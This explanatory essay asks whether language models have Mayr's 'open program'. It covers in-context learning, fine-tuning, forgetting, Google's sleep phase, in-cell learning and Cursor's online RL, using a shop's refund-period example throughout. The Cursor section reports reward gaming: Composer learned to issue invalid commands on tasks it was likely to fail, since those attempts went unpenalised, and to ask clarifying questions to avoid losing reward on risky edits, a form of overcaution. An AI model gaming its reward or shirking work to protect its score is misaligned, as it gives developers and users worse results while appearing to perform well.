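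A more awkward problem for the release baseline is that release is a business decision. If one company publishes a model and a second company fine-tunes it on legal documents and sells the result, the fine-tuning counts as experience when the baseline is the first release, but as inheritance when it is the second. Anyone using this baseline therefore has to say which version they mean.

It also requires an individual whose lifetime begins at release. In a 1961 passage later posted to the email discussion group Darwin-L (1993), Mayr described the DNA program of each fertilized egg as "completely individualistic and yet also species-specific". Copies of a released model, however, are identical, and the same copy may serve thousands of people. For a business, it makes sense to treat the assistant it runs as the individual, starting from the day the business begins using a particular version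 of the model. It is harder to say whether a database can be part of that individual.

In pretraining, a model learns from text that mostly records what other people did and thought. This makes "experience" a less obvious name for pretraining, though it doesn't make pretraining an inheritance. The computer scientists Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed aim instead to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

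On balance, the release baseline is better for judging whether a deployed model is open, as long as no one takes it as a finding about what pretraining is.

### A test based on Mayr's definition

Five questions follow fairly naturally from Mayr's definition of an open program and his remarks about animals, though he never turned the definition into a test for machines.

| Question | What the definition requires | What it leaves open |
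|---|---|---|
| Does experience change later behavior? | It can, by a route built into the system | How much behavior changes |
| Where does the information stay? | Somewhere that lets it guide the system | Whether that is the weights, the context or an outside store |
| How long does it last? | Beyond the moment it arrives | Whether that means minutes or years |
| What can the system take in? | Something that its inheritance lacked | How wide the range is, and what it excludes |
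| Who decides what to store? | Nothing | Whether it is the developer, the customer, the user or the system |

The requirement of a built-in route excludes accidental changes. If a damaged file changed some of a model's weights, and therefore its answers, that would not make the model open. The requirement that information persist after it arrives is an interpretation of Mayr's word "incorporated", and it distinguishes learning from a momentary response such as a blink.

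Everything in the right-hand column helps to compare systems but cannot disqualify one. The last question matters a great deal for a machine that strangers can talk to, but it hardly arises for a gosling, because no customer or developer decides what a gosling should remember.

This test is easier to run on a model than on an animal. Even identical twins have different lives, but an engineer can start two copies of a model with the same weights, give one of them a new fact, and later ask both the same question. A model's word choice is often partly random, so the engineer should repeat the comparison many times. If the two copies' answers still differ consistently, the new fact is the cause.

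### A shop changes its refund period

Suppose an online shop runs a customer assistant on a released model. On June 1 the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14 for new orders. The model's training text included the shop's old web pages, so its weights favor the answer "30 days". On the release baseline, the assistant has inherited information that is now wrong.

On June 23, a customer asks to return a kettle she ordered on June 3. Twenty days have passed, so the right answer is no. If she had ordered it on May 20 and asked on June 9, twenty days would also have passed, but the old rule would apply and the answer would be yes. An assistant that had only picked up the phrase "14 days" would get this second case wrong.

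The shop also needs the assistant to get both cases right in new conversations with other customers. The shop still promises delivery within 30 days, so the assistant must not change that to 14 days too. And if a customer types that the refund period is now 90 days, the assistant should not accept the claim or repeat it to the next customer.

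## In-context learning: adapting without changing the weights, 2020 to 2026

The shop's simplest option is to paste a notice about the new refund period into the assistant's context. The best-known early evidence that a language model can adapt this way came from GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, in 2020.

In 2020, developers usually prepared a model for a task by fine-tuning it on thousands or more labeled examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, instead put worked examples, typically 10 to 100, in GPT-3's context and left its weights unchanged. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. Larger versions of the model gained more from examples than smaller ones.

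Some tests with invented words are better evidence of in-context learning than the trivia tests. One prompt contained a definition of "Gigamuru" as a type of Japanese musical instrument and a request for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote one about an uncle's gift that the speaker loves to play at home. Because the word was made up, the model must have taken its meaning from the prompt.

Brown and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples in its prompt or only used them to recognize tasks from its training. They suspected that the answer varies by task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during pretraining, for instance, but it probably learned the invented words from the examples. They added that it's also unclear which things people learn from scratch.

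### How a frozen model can change its answers

A frozen model is a fixed function whose input includes its context. It can therefore give different answers in different contexts without learning anything, just as a function that adds two numbers gives 5 for 2 and 3, and 9 for 2 and 7. It is harder to explain how a fixed function can work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case.

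A transformer processes text in a series of layers, each with two main steps. In the attention step, the network calculates how relevant the earlier pieces of text are to each piece and mixes in information from them. A feed-forward step then transforms the result for each piece separately. The numbers that pass from step to step, called activations, depend on both the text and the weights, which determine how the network mixes the information.

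### A learning method inside a fixed network

Researchers studied this ability with linear regression, a problem whose best solution is known. A hidden rule multiplies each number in a list by its own coefficient and adds up the results. The learner sees several lists with their totals and has to predict the total for a new list.

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a small transformer on such problems, each with 20 random coefficients, and on no text. They then tested it on new rules without changing its weights. Its error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where ignoring the examples gives about 1. Least squares, the standard statistical method, needs 20 examples to find 20 unknown coefficients exactly, so the network was nearly as good as possible.

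The network must have carried out some procedure that works for rules that weren't in its training data, because memory can't explain this result. It was trained on 32 million sets of coefficients, but using even the closest of these to a new rule would have given an error of about 0.2, more than 300 times the network's error.

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) proved that a transformer with suitable fixed weights can carry out a step of gradient descent while it processes its input. Gradient descent, the method that normally trains networks, starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error.

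Suppose the hidden rule is *y* = 3*x*, and the learner has to find the slope, 3. It starts with a guess of *s* = 0 and after each example changes the guess to *s* − 0.2(*sx* − *y*)*x*. The example *x* = 2, *y* = 6 raises the guess to 2.4, and the example *x* = 1, *y* = 3 then raises it to 2.52. In a transformer that works this way, the weights contain the procedure for improving the guess, but the guess itself is an activation, so it can change while the weights stay the same.

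The proof shows that a transformer can do this, but it doesn't show that trained transformers do. The trained networks matched least squares much more closely than they matched a single step of gradient descent. The researchers also read estimates of the coefficients from the activations in the later layers, though they called this evidence preliminary.

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes the training as "learning a learning algorithm". On the release baseline, such a network inherits a way of taking information from experience, which an open program needs. But these networks were trained on only one kind of problem, unlike language models.

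### Context as a change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues at Google showed in *Learning without training* (2025) that adding context has exactly the same effect on a layer's output as leaving it out and changing some of the layer's weights.

Suppose the context is the shop's notice, and the model is processing one word of a customer's question. The theorem uses these quantities:

- *a* is the list of numbers that the attention step produces for that word without the notice.
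- *d* is the difference that the notice makes, so the list with the notice is *a* + *d*.
- *W* is the grid of weights by which the feed-forward step first multiplies the list.
- Δ*W* is the change to *W* that would replace the notice.

The change is

Δ*W* = (*Wd*) *a*<sup>T</sup> / ‖*a*‖<sup>2</sup>

where *a*<sup>T</sup> is *a* written as a row and ‖*a*‖<sup>2</sup> is the sum of the squares of its entries. To see why it works, multiply Δ*W* by *a*. The product *a*<sup>T</sup>*a* equals ‖*a*‖<sup>2</sup> and cancels the denominator, which leaves *Wd*. The changed weights therefore turn *a* into *Wa* + *Wd*, and the original weights turn *a* + *d* into the same thing. The formula needs *a* to have at least one nonzero entry. Many other changes to *W* would also work, but this is the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

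Real lists have thousands of entries, but two are enough to check the formula. Let *W* have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), and let *a* = (1, 1) and *d* = (2, 0).

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output without the notice | *W* times (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Output with the notice | *W* times (3, 1) | (6, 4) |
| Effect of the notice | *Wd* | (4, 2) |
| Change to the weights | (4, 2) times the row (1, 1), divided by 2 | rows (2, 2) and (1, 1) |
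| Changed weights | *W* + Δ*W* | rows (4, 2) and (2, 2) |
| Output of the changed weights without the notice | (*W* + Δ*W*) times (1, 1) | (6, 4) |

Both rows of Δ*W* are multiples of (1, 1), so Δ*W* has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero change can have.

Now suppose another word gives *a* = (1, −1), and the notice again adds (2, 0). The output with the notice should be (6, 2), but the weights that worked for the first word give (2, 0), the same as without the notice. The second word needs its own Δ*W*, so the notice isn't equivalent to one new set of weights that the model uses for the rest of the conversation. The computer doesn't actually change the weights for either word.

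For a whole transformer, the equivalence also requires a small adjustment to a second group of weights. Dherin and colleagues included this adjustment when they checked the equivalence in a ten-layer network, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the result to other positions in the text but left models trained on language for future work.

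The theorem holds for any weights and any context, including an untrained network reading nonsense, so it doesn't show that context briefly retrains the model. An experiment in the same paper gives a better reason to call the process learning. The researchers gave a trained network regression examples in its context and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples. Its error fell in much the same way in both cases, and the calculated changes to the weights pointed in similar directions to the real ones. The similarity is striking, but it was again shown only in networks trained for regression.

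### New content or a trained choice?

A context could supply content that the model's training left open, as the first suitable object supplies what a gosling's following program lacks. Or it could merely select among behaviors that training had already completed, as temperature or food selects an ant's caste. This would be a much weaker kind of openness, called cue-selected openness.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that in-context learning is close to selection. A document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a model that predicts text has to infer these from the opening. Examples in a prompt might similarly help the model infer which familiar concept they share.

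One way to test this is to change the labels on the examples in a prompt. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) did this in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, using 16 sets of classification problems, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative. In some prompts they gave each example a random label. A model that still did well must have recognized the task, because it couldn't have learned the right labels from the examples. In other prompts they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, assigned anew each time, so a model could succeed only by using the pairings in its context.

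Even the smallest models beat chance with random labels, and neither a larger model nor more examples helped much. Size and extra examples helped far more when the labels were arbitrary symbols. The largest GPT-3 model and a 66-billion-weight model from Meta needed only 16 examples to do as well with the symbols as with the ordinary labels. So models seem both to recognize tasks from their training and to learn new pairings, and the larger ones are much better at learning new pairings. Pan and colleagues cautioned that even this apparent learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which a model matches the pattern of the examples to something from its training.

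Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) controlled all of the training in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, so they could separate the possibilities more cleanly. They trained transformers on regression problems with a limited number of hidden rules, then tested them on problems with new rules. A network trained on few rules combined the ones that best fit the examples, as if no others existed, and so did badly when the true rule was new.

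When trained on up to 2<sup>14</sup> rules (roughly 16,000), a network relied more on those rules the more it practiced them. With 2<sup>15</sup> rules (roughly 33,000) or more, further practice brought the network closer to a general method that works for any rule, even though combining the familiar rules would have scored slightly better in training. The network's design was the same in both cases, so whether its openness was cue-selected or content-supplying depended on how varied its training had been.

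Nobody can count the tasks in a language model's training text in this way. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the ability to recognize tasks competes with the ability to learn new ones during pretraining, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning. Models may therefore differ in how much they depend on recognition.

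The shop could run its own test by drawing a refund period at random from 1 to 365 days, putting it in the notice and asking about orders of different ages. If the answers follow the notice for every period, the context supplies about 8.5 bits of information (log<sub>2</sub> 365), compared with at most one bit for an ant's caste. It seems much simpler to say that training prepared one behavior with a gap for the number than to say that it prepared 365 separate behaviors and the notice selects one. The model already needs to know what a refund is and how to count days, but a gosling also inherits a good deal before it learns whom to follow.

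### Learning, but not robustly

Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of York, applied a stricter standard in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025). The paper starts from a formal theory in which a learner has learned a task only if its error stays low when the test cases come from a different distribution than its examples. In-context learning can meet this definition in principle. The study measured how well GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE did in practice, with 1.89 million predictions for each.

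The nine tasks included finding a pattern in a string of letters, checking a route through a maze and calculating the balance in a vending machine. They used as little ordinary language as possible so that the models had to rely on the examples. About 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that had really learned a task could score at most 95%.

| Task | Best accuracy, averaged over the models |
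|---|---|
| Finding a fixed pattern in a string | 94% |
| Checking a route through a maze | 63% |
| Checking whether one string reverses another | 61% |
| Calculating a vending machine's balance | 16% |

The models usually did best with 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful people often give. With that many, the wording of the instructions hardly mattered, and random words in their place often worked about as well. But accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples. It fell more than three times as steeply when the prompt had the model write out intermediate steps as when it contained only examples. De Wynter concluded that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one.

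The four models are now old, and the study left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Its standard is also stricter than Mayr's. The feeding program of Garcia's rats still counts as open, even though they failed to link a light with illness. An open program can be narrow and unreliable outside the conditions that shaped it, though the shop has good reason to care about reliability.

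### What recent models miss in their context

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University, resembles the shop's problem more closely. Experts wrote 500 long contexts containing material unlikely to be in the models' training data, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for a new product, and 1,899 tasks that depend on this material. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved only 23.7%, and the average was 17.2%.

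These scores understate how many criteria the models meet, because solving a task requires meeting all of its criteria, about 17 on average. If a model met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. *ContextGuard* (2026) notes that a model can reason correctly and still fail because of a few scattered requirements. The ten models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

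The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery and demanded a command that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, which was not in the manual provided in the context. But its alternative plan left out the airspace request that the manual required and didn't specify which drone to send or where. Across the ten models, Dou and colleagues found that 55% to 66% of failed answers ignored something in the context and 60% to 66% misused something, with many doing both.

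Missing information doesn't seem to be the main reason. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the benchmark's requirements to something in the task or its context. It also tested twelve existing methods for helping models use a context, and they did only slightly better than providing the whole text.

The models did worst on tasks that required working out a law from data or reasoning inside a simulated environment. They solved about 12% of these, roughly six percentage points less than when the context included the rules. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports a similar difficulty when a model has to infer how a set of states connect and then use that layout in a new task. Open-weight models did poorly, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better, especially when the states formed a simple line.

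*CLBench-V* (2026), a benchmark that includes images, tests the use of new facts separately from the learning of new rules, and different models performed best on each. A new refund period is mostly a new fact for a rule the model already has, so the shop needs one of the easier kinds of in-context learning, although the notice must also specify which orders it covers.

### Flexibility and retention

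A system that can learn from its context may need less change to its weights. In *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) studied small networks that could learn in both ways. After training on related problems, the networks had to sort items with two features into two categories.

When one feature determined the category and the examples were grouped by category, the networks inferred the rule from context almost perfectly. Errors drive changes to the weights, and the networks made so few that further training changed the weights very little. When the category depended on both features together, learning from context failed, and the errors changed the weights much more. But if training then covered one category at a time, the networks lost what they had learned about the other, an example of catastrophic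 forgetting.

Russin and colleagues compare in-context learning with human working memory, which lets people pick up a rule quickly but can leave them with a weaker lasting memory of it. In-context learning is similarly fast and flexible, but little of what a model learns this way lasts.

A frozen model is the extreme case, because its weights can't change however many errors it makes. The trade-off could still matter if the shop later trained the model on past conversations that still included the notice. The model would already be giving the right answers, so the training would probably do little to replace "30 days" in its weights.

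### The refund notice comes and goes

Suppose the shop adds a notice to the context saying the refund period is 14 days for orders placed from June 1 and 30 days for earlier ones. If the assistant uses the notice correctly, it refuses a refund for the kettle ordered on June 3, allows one for the kettle ordered on May 20, and leaves the delivery promise at 30 days.

Then the shop removes the notice and starts a new conversation. The same customer asks about the same kettle, and the assistant goes back to "30 days", the answer its weights make most likely.

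A customer who types that the refund period is now 90 days also adds to the context. The assistant may treat her claim as true, and in-context learning doesn't guarantee that it will give the shop's text more authority than hers. But her claim can't affect the next customer's conversation, which has its own context. For the same reason, a customer's genuine correction is lost when the conversation ends.

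### Does an open program need a lasting memory?

Mayr set no minimum time for an open program to keep new information. Kawecki's ordinary fruit flies learned a lesson even though they forgot most of it within an hour. Keeping a fact for only an hour is likewise a poor reason to deny that a model has an open program.

A better objection is that the model doesn't keep the fact at all. The notice is still in the context when the customer asks her question, so the model may just be responding to a present stimulus, as in a blink reflex. On this view, the context is a long stimulus that adds nothing to the behavior program.

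That is a fair description of the weights on their own, but they can't answer anyone without a running system that stores the conversation and supplies it for each new word of the answer. In that system, the notice is there before the customer asks anything and affects every later answer about refunds, whereas a blink uses information once. The case is even stronger when the context contains only worked examples, because the model has to extract an unstated rule.

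Mayr's definition does not require a permanent change, so a frozen model with a context can be open to new information about the refund period within a conversation, but it is closed to that information from one conversation to the next. If two copies of the assistant spent a month with different customers, both would still give the next person who asked about a kettle the same range of answers. For the assistant to keep using the new period, the shop has to supply the notice in every conversation or change the weights.

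## Fine-tuning and continual learning: changing the weights after release, up to 2026

If the shop doesn't want to supply its notice in every conversation, it can fine-tune the model's weights to favor "14 days". Every copy that runs the new weights should then give the new answer without the notice in its context. This lasting change looks like the most obvious way for experience to enter an open program, although somebody has to start the training, choose the examples and install the result, while a gosling learns without anyone doing these things for it.

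### One step of fine-tuning

A fine-tuning step starts with the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's prediction was. If the model gave the right next piece of text a probability of *p*, the loss is −ln *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. The gradient then gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The update moves each weight the other way:

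new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

A made-up model with three weights can only answer "14 days" or "30 days". The weight *s* affects its answers to all questions about a number of days, *r* only to those about refunds, and *d* only to those about delivery. The model's score is *s* + *r* for a refund question and *s* + *d* for a delivery question, and a score of *z* gives "14 days" a probability of 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). All three weights start at −1, so both scores are −2 and the model answers "30 days" to either question with a probability of 88%.

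The shop now trains the model on refunds alone, with "14 days" as the right answer. The probability of that answer is 0.12, so the loss is 2.13. The gradient for each weight, *s* and *r*, is *p* − 1, or −0.88. With a learning rate of 1, both weights rise from −1 to −0.12, which raises the probability of "14 days" to 0.44.

| Updates | Refund question: "14 days" (now right) | Delivery question: "30 days" (still right) |
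|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | 44% | 75% |
| 2 | 71% | 64% |
| 3 | 81% | 57% |

The delivery answer gets worse, although the shop never trained the model on delivery, because both answers depend on *s* and the loss measures only errors on refunds. This is a small example of catastrophic forgetting. In a real network, a weight can contribute to a great many answers, and each new round of training reduces the loss on the newest examples regardless of its effect on older ones. The usual remedy is rehearsal, which mixes old examples into the new training. Here, adding a few delivery questions would lower *d* while *s* went up.

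### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. A cheaper method leaves a layer's grid of weights *W* alone and trains two thin grids, *B* and *A*, whose product the computer adds to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter gives *B* 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, or 1/128 as many. The price is that *BA* can have a rank of at most 16, so it can't make every possible change to *W*. (The weight change that would replace a notice in the context has rank one, but no computer actually makes it.)

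A developer can keep the adapter as a separate file and remove it later, or merge it permanently by adding *BA* to *W*. Either way, the adapter can affect answers unrelated to its training examples, so it doesn't prevent forgetting.

### Twenty invented facts

The shop will probably have to change more than one rule over the years. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when new facts keep arriving. They taught twenty invented facts, one after another, to a version of the open-weight model Qwen3 with about 4 billion weights. One fact was that zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a new rank-16 adapter for each fact and merged it into the model before starting on the next.

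In the simplest condition, training repeated one statement of the fact in two formats. In another, training used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact, and contrasts with what people normally believe. The test questions were new, and one asked whether a zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict grading, the model had to answer that the vessel would melt. Lenient grading also accepted an answer that stated the fact without answering the question.

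Right after learning a fact from repeated statements, the model scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading. It could often recite the fact but not use it. After training on varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Training eight times as long on the repeated statements did not consistently help the model apply them.

The researchers also tried to move the fact from the prompt into the weights through distillation. A "teacher" copy of the model has the fact in its prompt, and a "student" copy without the fact learns to imitate the teacher. The student can learn from answers the teacher wrote in advance, or it can write its own answers and learn to match the probabilities the teacher would have given each next word.

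| How the model learned each fact | Strict accuracy on the first 19 facts, after all 20 |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Distillation from the teacher's answers | 13% |
| Distillation on the student's own answers | 27% or 31%, depending on how training measured the mismatch |
| Varied examples | 46% |

With a second set of invented facts, the model scored about 3% after repeated statements and 37% after varied examples.

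Placing a fact in the prompt worked much better. On questions that required applying a fact or combining it with other knowledge, the model trained on varied examples scored about 46% from its weights alone and 77% with the same facts in its prompt. For the shop, this is a strong argument for the notice.

In another experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more. How much it forgot the first fact depended mainly on how they taught the later ones. Accuracy on the first fact was 44% to 48% when they taught the later facts with varied examples, and 8% to 9% when they used repeated statements. How they taught the first fact made no clear difference. However, training on repeated statements also changes the weights more, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the effect.

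The facts had not entirely disappeared. In 54 cases, the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact but typically kept 69% of the gain in the log-probability of that fact's statement. About two-thirds of its wrong answers in those cases contained material from a fact it had learned later, so it may have failed partly because it substituted newer facts for older ones. But the researchers didn't show that the lost facts could be recovered, and the facts they used mostly contradicted common knowledge, which may make them harder to learn than a new refund period.

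### Google's "sleep" phase

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". *Language Models Need Sleep*, a paper from Google (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), proposes a possible cure: a model that alternates between taking in new text and a "sleep" phase in which it receives little or none.

The design builds on Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*. An ordinary transformer has a context that changes constantly and feed-forward weights that stay fixed after training. The sleep model adds feed-forward blocks that update at different rates, so that some hold information briefly and others for much longer. Before a fast block changes, the system

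1. calculates the change but does not apply it yet;
2. adds a small low-rank set of new weights to the next, slower block;
3. trains only those new weights, so that the model with the pending change imitates the model as it was before;
4. applies the change to the fast block.

The slower block's old weights stay frozen during this process, so the new information can't overwrite them. In the phase the researchers call dreaming, the model generates its own training text about the new material. The system scores each piece by whether training on it improves the model's performance, and uses the scores to teach the model to write more useful text.

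The researchers tested how well the model answered questions about a passage that was no longer in its context. The untrained model got 31.9% right, and ordinary fine-tuning on the passage raised this only to 33.4%. The full sleep method reached 48.9%. Without dreaming it reached only 35.7%, so much of the benefit comes from the examples the model writes itself. This fits the finding that varied examples work better than repetition. With 200 passages, the full method still reached 46.2%.

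A harder test was translating from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages the model had not seen in pretraining. When the model was given the languages one after the other, in-context learning alone lost most of its gains. A version with three stages of consolidation did almost as well as when it learned each language separately. Ordinary fine-tuning caused catastrophic forgetting of at least one language.

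Behrouz and colleagues argue that a network forgets because it has to overwrite old weights when it has no room for new knowledge, so the model needs to grow. This is hard to reconcile with the zorvathine study, because twenty short facts can hardly fill 4 billion weights. Adding new weights may still help by keeping new training away from the weights that older answers use, as a separate weight for each topic would have done in the refund example. But the supply of new weights is limited. The researchers suggest that a developer could build in spare weights from the start and switch them on gradually.

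### Learning without changing the released file

Even an update that causes no forgetting produces a new model file, but Liu, Lu and colleagues (*In-Cell Learning*, 2026) found a way to change a model's knowledge without altering its released file. The method relies on the compressed form in which developers often release models.

A 4-bit file stores each weight as one of 16 codes, with a scale that a block of weights shares. Suppose that three neighboring codes stand for 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. Any value between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to the middle code, and this range is the weight's cell. The running model normally uses exactly 0.30, but it could use 0.34 and the weight would still round to the same code. The researchers store new knowledge in this leftover room. They calculate each running weight as

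running weight = released value + *M* × tanh(*u*)

where *M* is the largest move they allow inside the cell and *u* comes from a low-rank adapter. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so no amount of training can push the weight out of its cell. (Rounding has to use the released scales, and the file has to store them precisely enough.) The update is a separate file, and subtracting it restores the original model.

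The method wrote 83% to 99% of a set of real facts into released versions of Qwen3 and Google's Gemma models. The researchers confirmed that the facts were new to six of the releases but did not check the three largest. The models could also combine facts learned from separate sentences, which suggests that they were not just reciting the sentences.

Forgetting remained a problem. After five later updates, a model retained only 19.3% of what it had learned from its first task. Rehearsing earlier material alongside each new task raised this to 84.8%. Even with rehearsal, a model that learned 3,000 facts in sequence recalled 31.0% of them, compared with 61.2% for a model trained on all of them at once.

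The room in the cells also runs out. The operator can renew it by rounding the updated weights to new codes, but this creates a new release. In two runs with a model of about 8 billion weights, the researchers taught six tasks, rehearsed throughout and renewed the room after every second task. The model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier task. But its recall of newly taught material fell over the six tasks, from 76% to 38% in one run and from 82% to 45% in the other.

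Liu and colleagues tested mainly factual knowledge. They suggest, as a future possibility, that the cells could also hold a change in behavior or updates a model makes to itself. They also leave open whether a model that has learned about a programming library this way can write working programs with it. The model picked out the right parameter names more often than before, but that is a much easier task.

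In-cell learning is unusually close to Mayr's picture of an animal whose genotype stays the same while experience adds information. The released file corresponds to the genotype, and the update contains what the model has acquired. After ordinary fine-tuning with a merge, inherited and acquired information are stored in the same numbers, and only someone who kept the old file can separate them.

### Products that retrain on their users' reactions

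Most deployed language models don't learn by changing their weights. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described large language models as "largely static" once deployed. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have said this as directly that autumn. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) discusses how Claude can learn from experience, but by organizing its memory, a process it also calls "dreaming".

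Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, is the clearest exception. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it on which suggestions people accept. In a simplified version of their method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer will accept a suggestion with a probability of *p*, the average reward for showing it is

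0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Showing a suggestion is therefore worthwhile only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. In September 2025, Cursor reported that a new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. It said that most other providers released a new model only every few months.

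Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle converts billions of pieces of text from user interactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and tests the result before release. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In comparisons between versions, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

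These gains are small, and the failures are more revealing. At first, Cursor discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a software tool. Training then made Composer more likely to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts were never penalized. Training also made Composer more likely to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

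Lorenz's schoolmarm argument also applies to Cursor's product. Evolution determined which results counted as good for Lorenz's animals, but Cursor's engineers have to decide this themselves, and they got it wrong at least twice.

Even at Cursor, each version's weights stay fixed while people use it, and their reactions affect only later versions. Other products change more slowly. *The road to better completions* describes how GitHub repeatedly revised the models behind its Copilot programming assistant, guided by developers' feedback.

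### Opening a program or replacing it

Fine-tuning fits two descriptions. The model may have an open program, with the training examples as its experience. Or the developer may be replacing one closed program with another, as a company does when it installs a new version of its accounting software.

Fine-tuning differs from revising accounting software in how the change is made. A programmer writes the software's new instructions, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a model supplies examples, and the training procedure determines which weights to change. Nobody at the shop needs to know which weights favor "30 days". The shop's choice of examples doesn't make the model's program closed, since Hasler's researchers chose the chemical that their salmon learned and the salmon's program was still open.

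But the salmon's own nervous system stored the smell. Mayr's definition requires a program "constituted in such a way" that it can take in information, and a frozen model can't store anything from a conversation in its weights. Changing them requires separate training software that someone has to run. If the shop fine-tunes its assistant once, replacement is the better description, at least on the release baseline. A developer's ability to train the weights further doesn't make the assistant's program open, just as a surgeon's ability to alter a cowbird's brain doesn't make the cowbird's program open.

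Cursor's case is different because the company built a process that regularly updates the model's weights using data from its use. If "the system" includes the software that collects users' reactions and trains the next version, then it has a built-in way for experience to change its later behavior.

Cursor's process seems closer to learning than to breeding, because users' reactions have already shaped each change before Cursor's tests accept or reject it. Releasing only the versions that pass does resemble breeding. Kawecki's researchers bred from the flies' eggs that met their standard, but this changed the population without passing on anything that a particular fly had learned.

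When a programmer rejects one of Tab's suggestions, the rejection may slightly change what every other programmer sees next, whereas a gosling that imprints on a person doesn't affect its siblings. Two programmers who use the same version of Tab get the same weights, however different their habits. As far as the weights are concerned, the individual with an open program is therefore Cursor's whole service, not a single user's copy.

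| Case | Who starts the update | Source of the information | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop fine-tunes its assistant once | The shop | Examples that the shop chose | Every copy that the shop runs |
| Cursor retrains Tab or Composer | Cursor, several times a day | Users' reactions to the model's output | Every copy of the new version |
| An operator makes an in-cell update | The operator | Documents that the operator chose | Copies that load the update file |
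| A model goes through Google's sleep phase | The system, on a schedule | Text that it has recently processed | The model itself |

The sleep model is still a research system, but it comes closest to an animal with an open program because it is designed to update its weights from experience on its own schedule.

Composer also has more than one possible release baseline, because Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. The first version that Cursor offered to customers is the useful baseline for judging whether Composer learns from its users. With that baseline, Cursor's earlier training in simulated environments doesn't count as experience.

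### Why old test results may no longer apply

A test result describes only the weights that were tested. After twenty updates with varied examples, the model in the zorvathine study fell from 81.0% to 62.3% on 100 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and following a format. Anyone relying on the earlier score would have greatly overestimated the model, although none of the twenty facts it was taught concerned those subjects.

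Liu and colleagues argue that the main burden of updating a deployed model is "loss of certification", not computing time. A released model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews, tests with other software, and sometimes an outside body's approval, all of which refer to one exact file. If an operator changes that file to correct a single policy, strictly speaking none of them applies to the new version.

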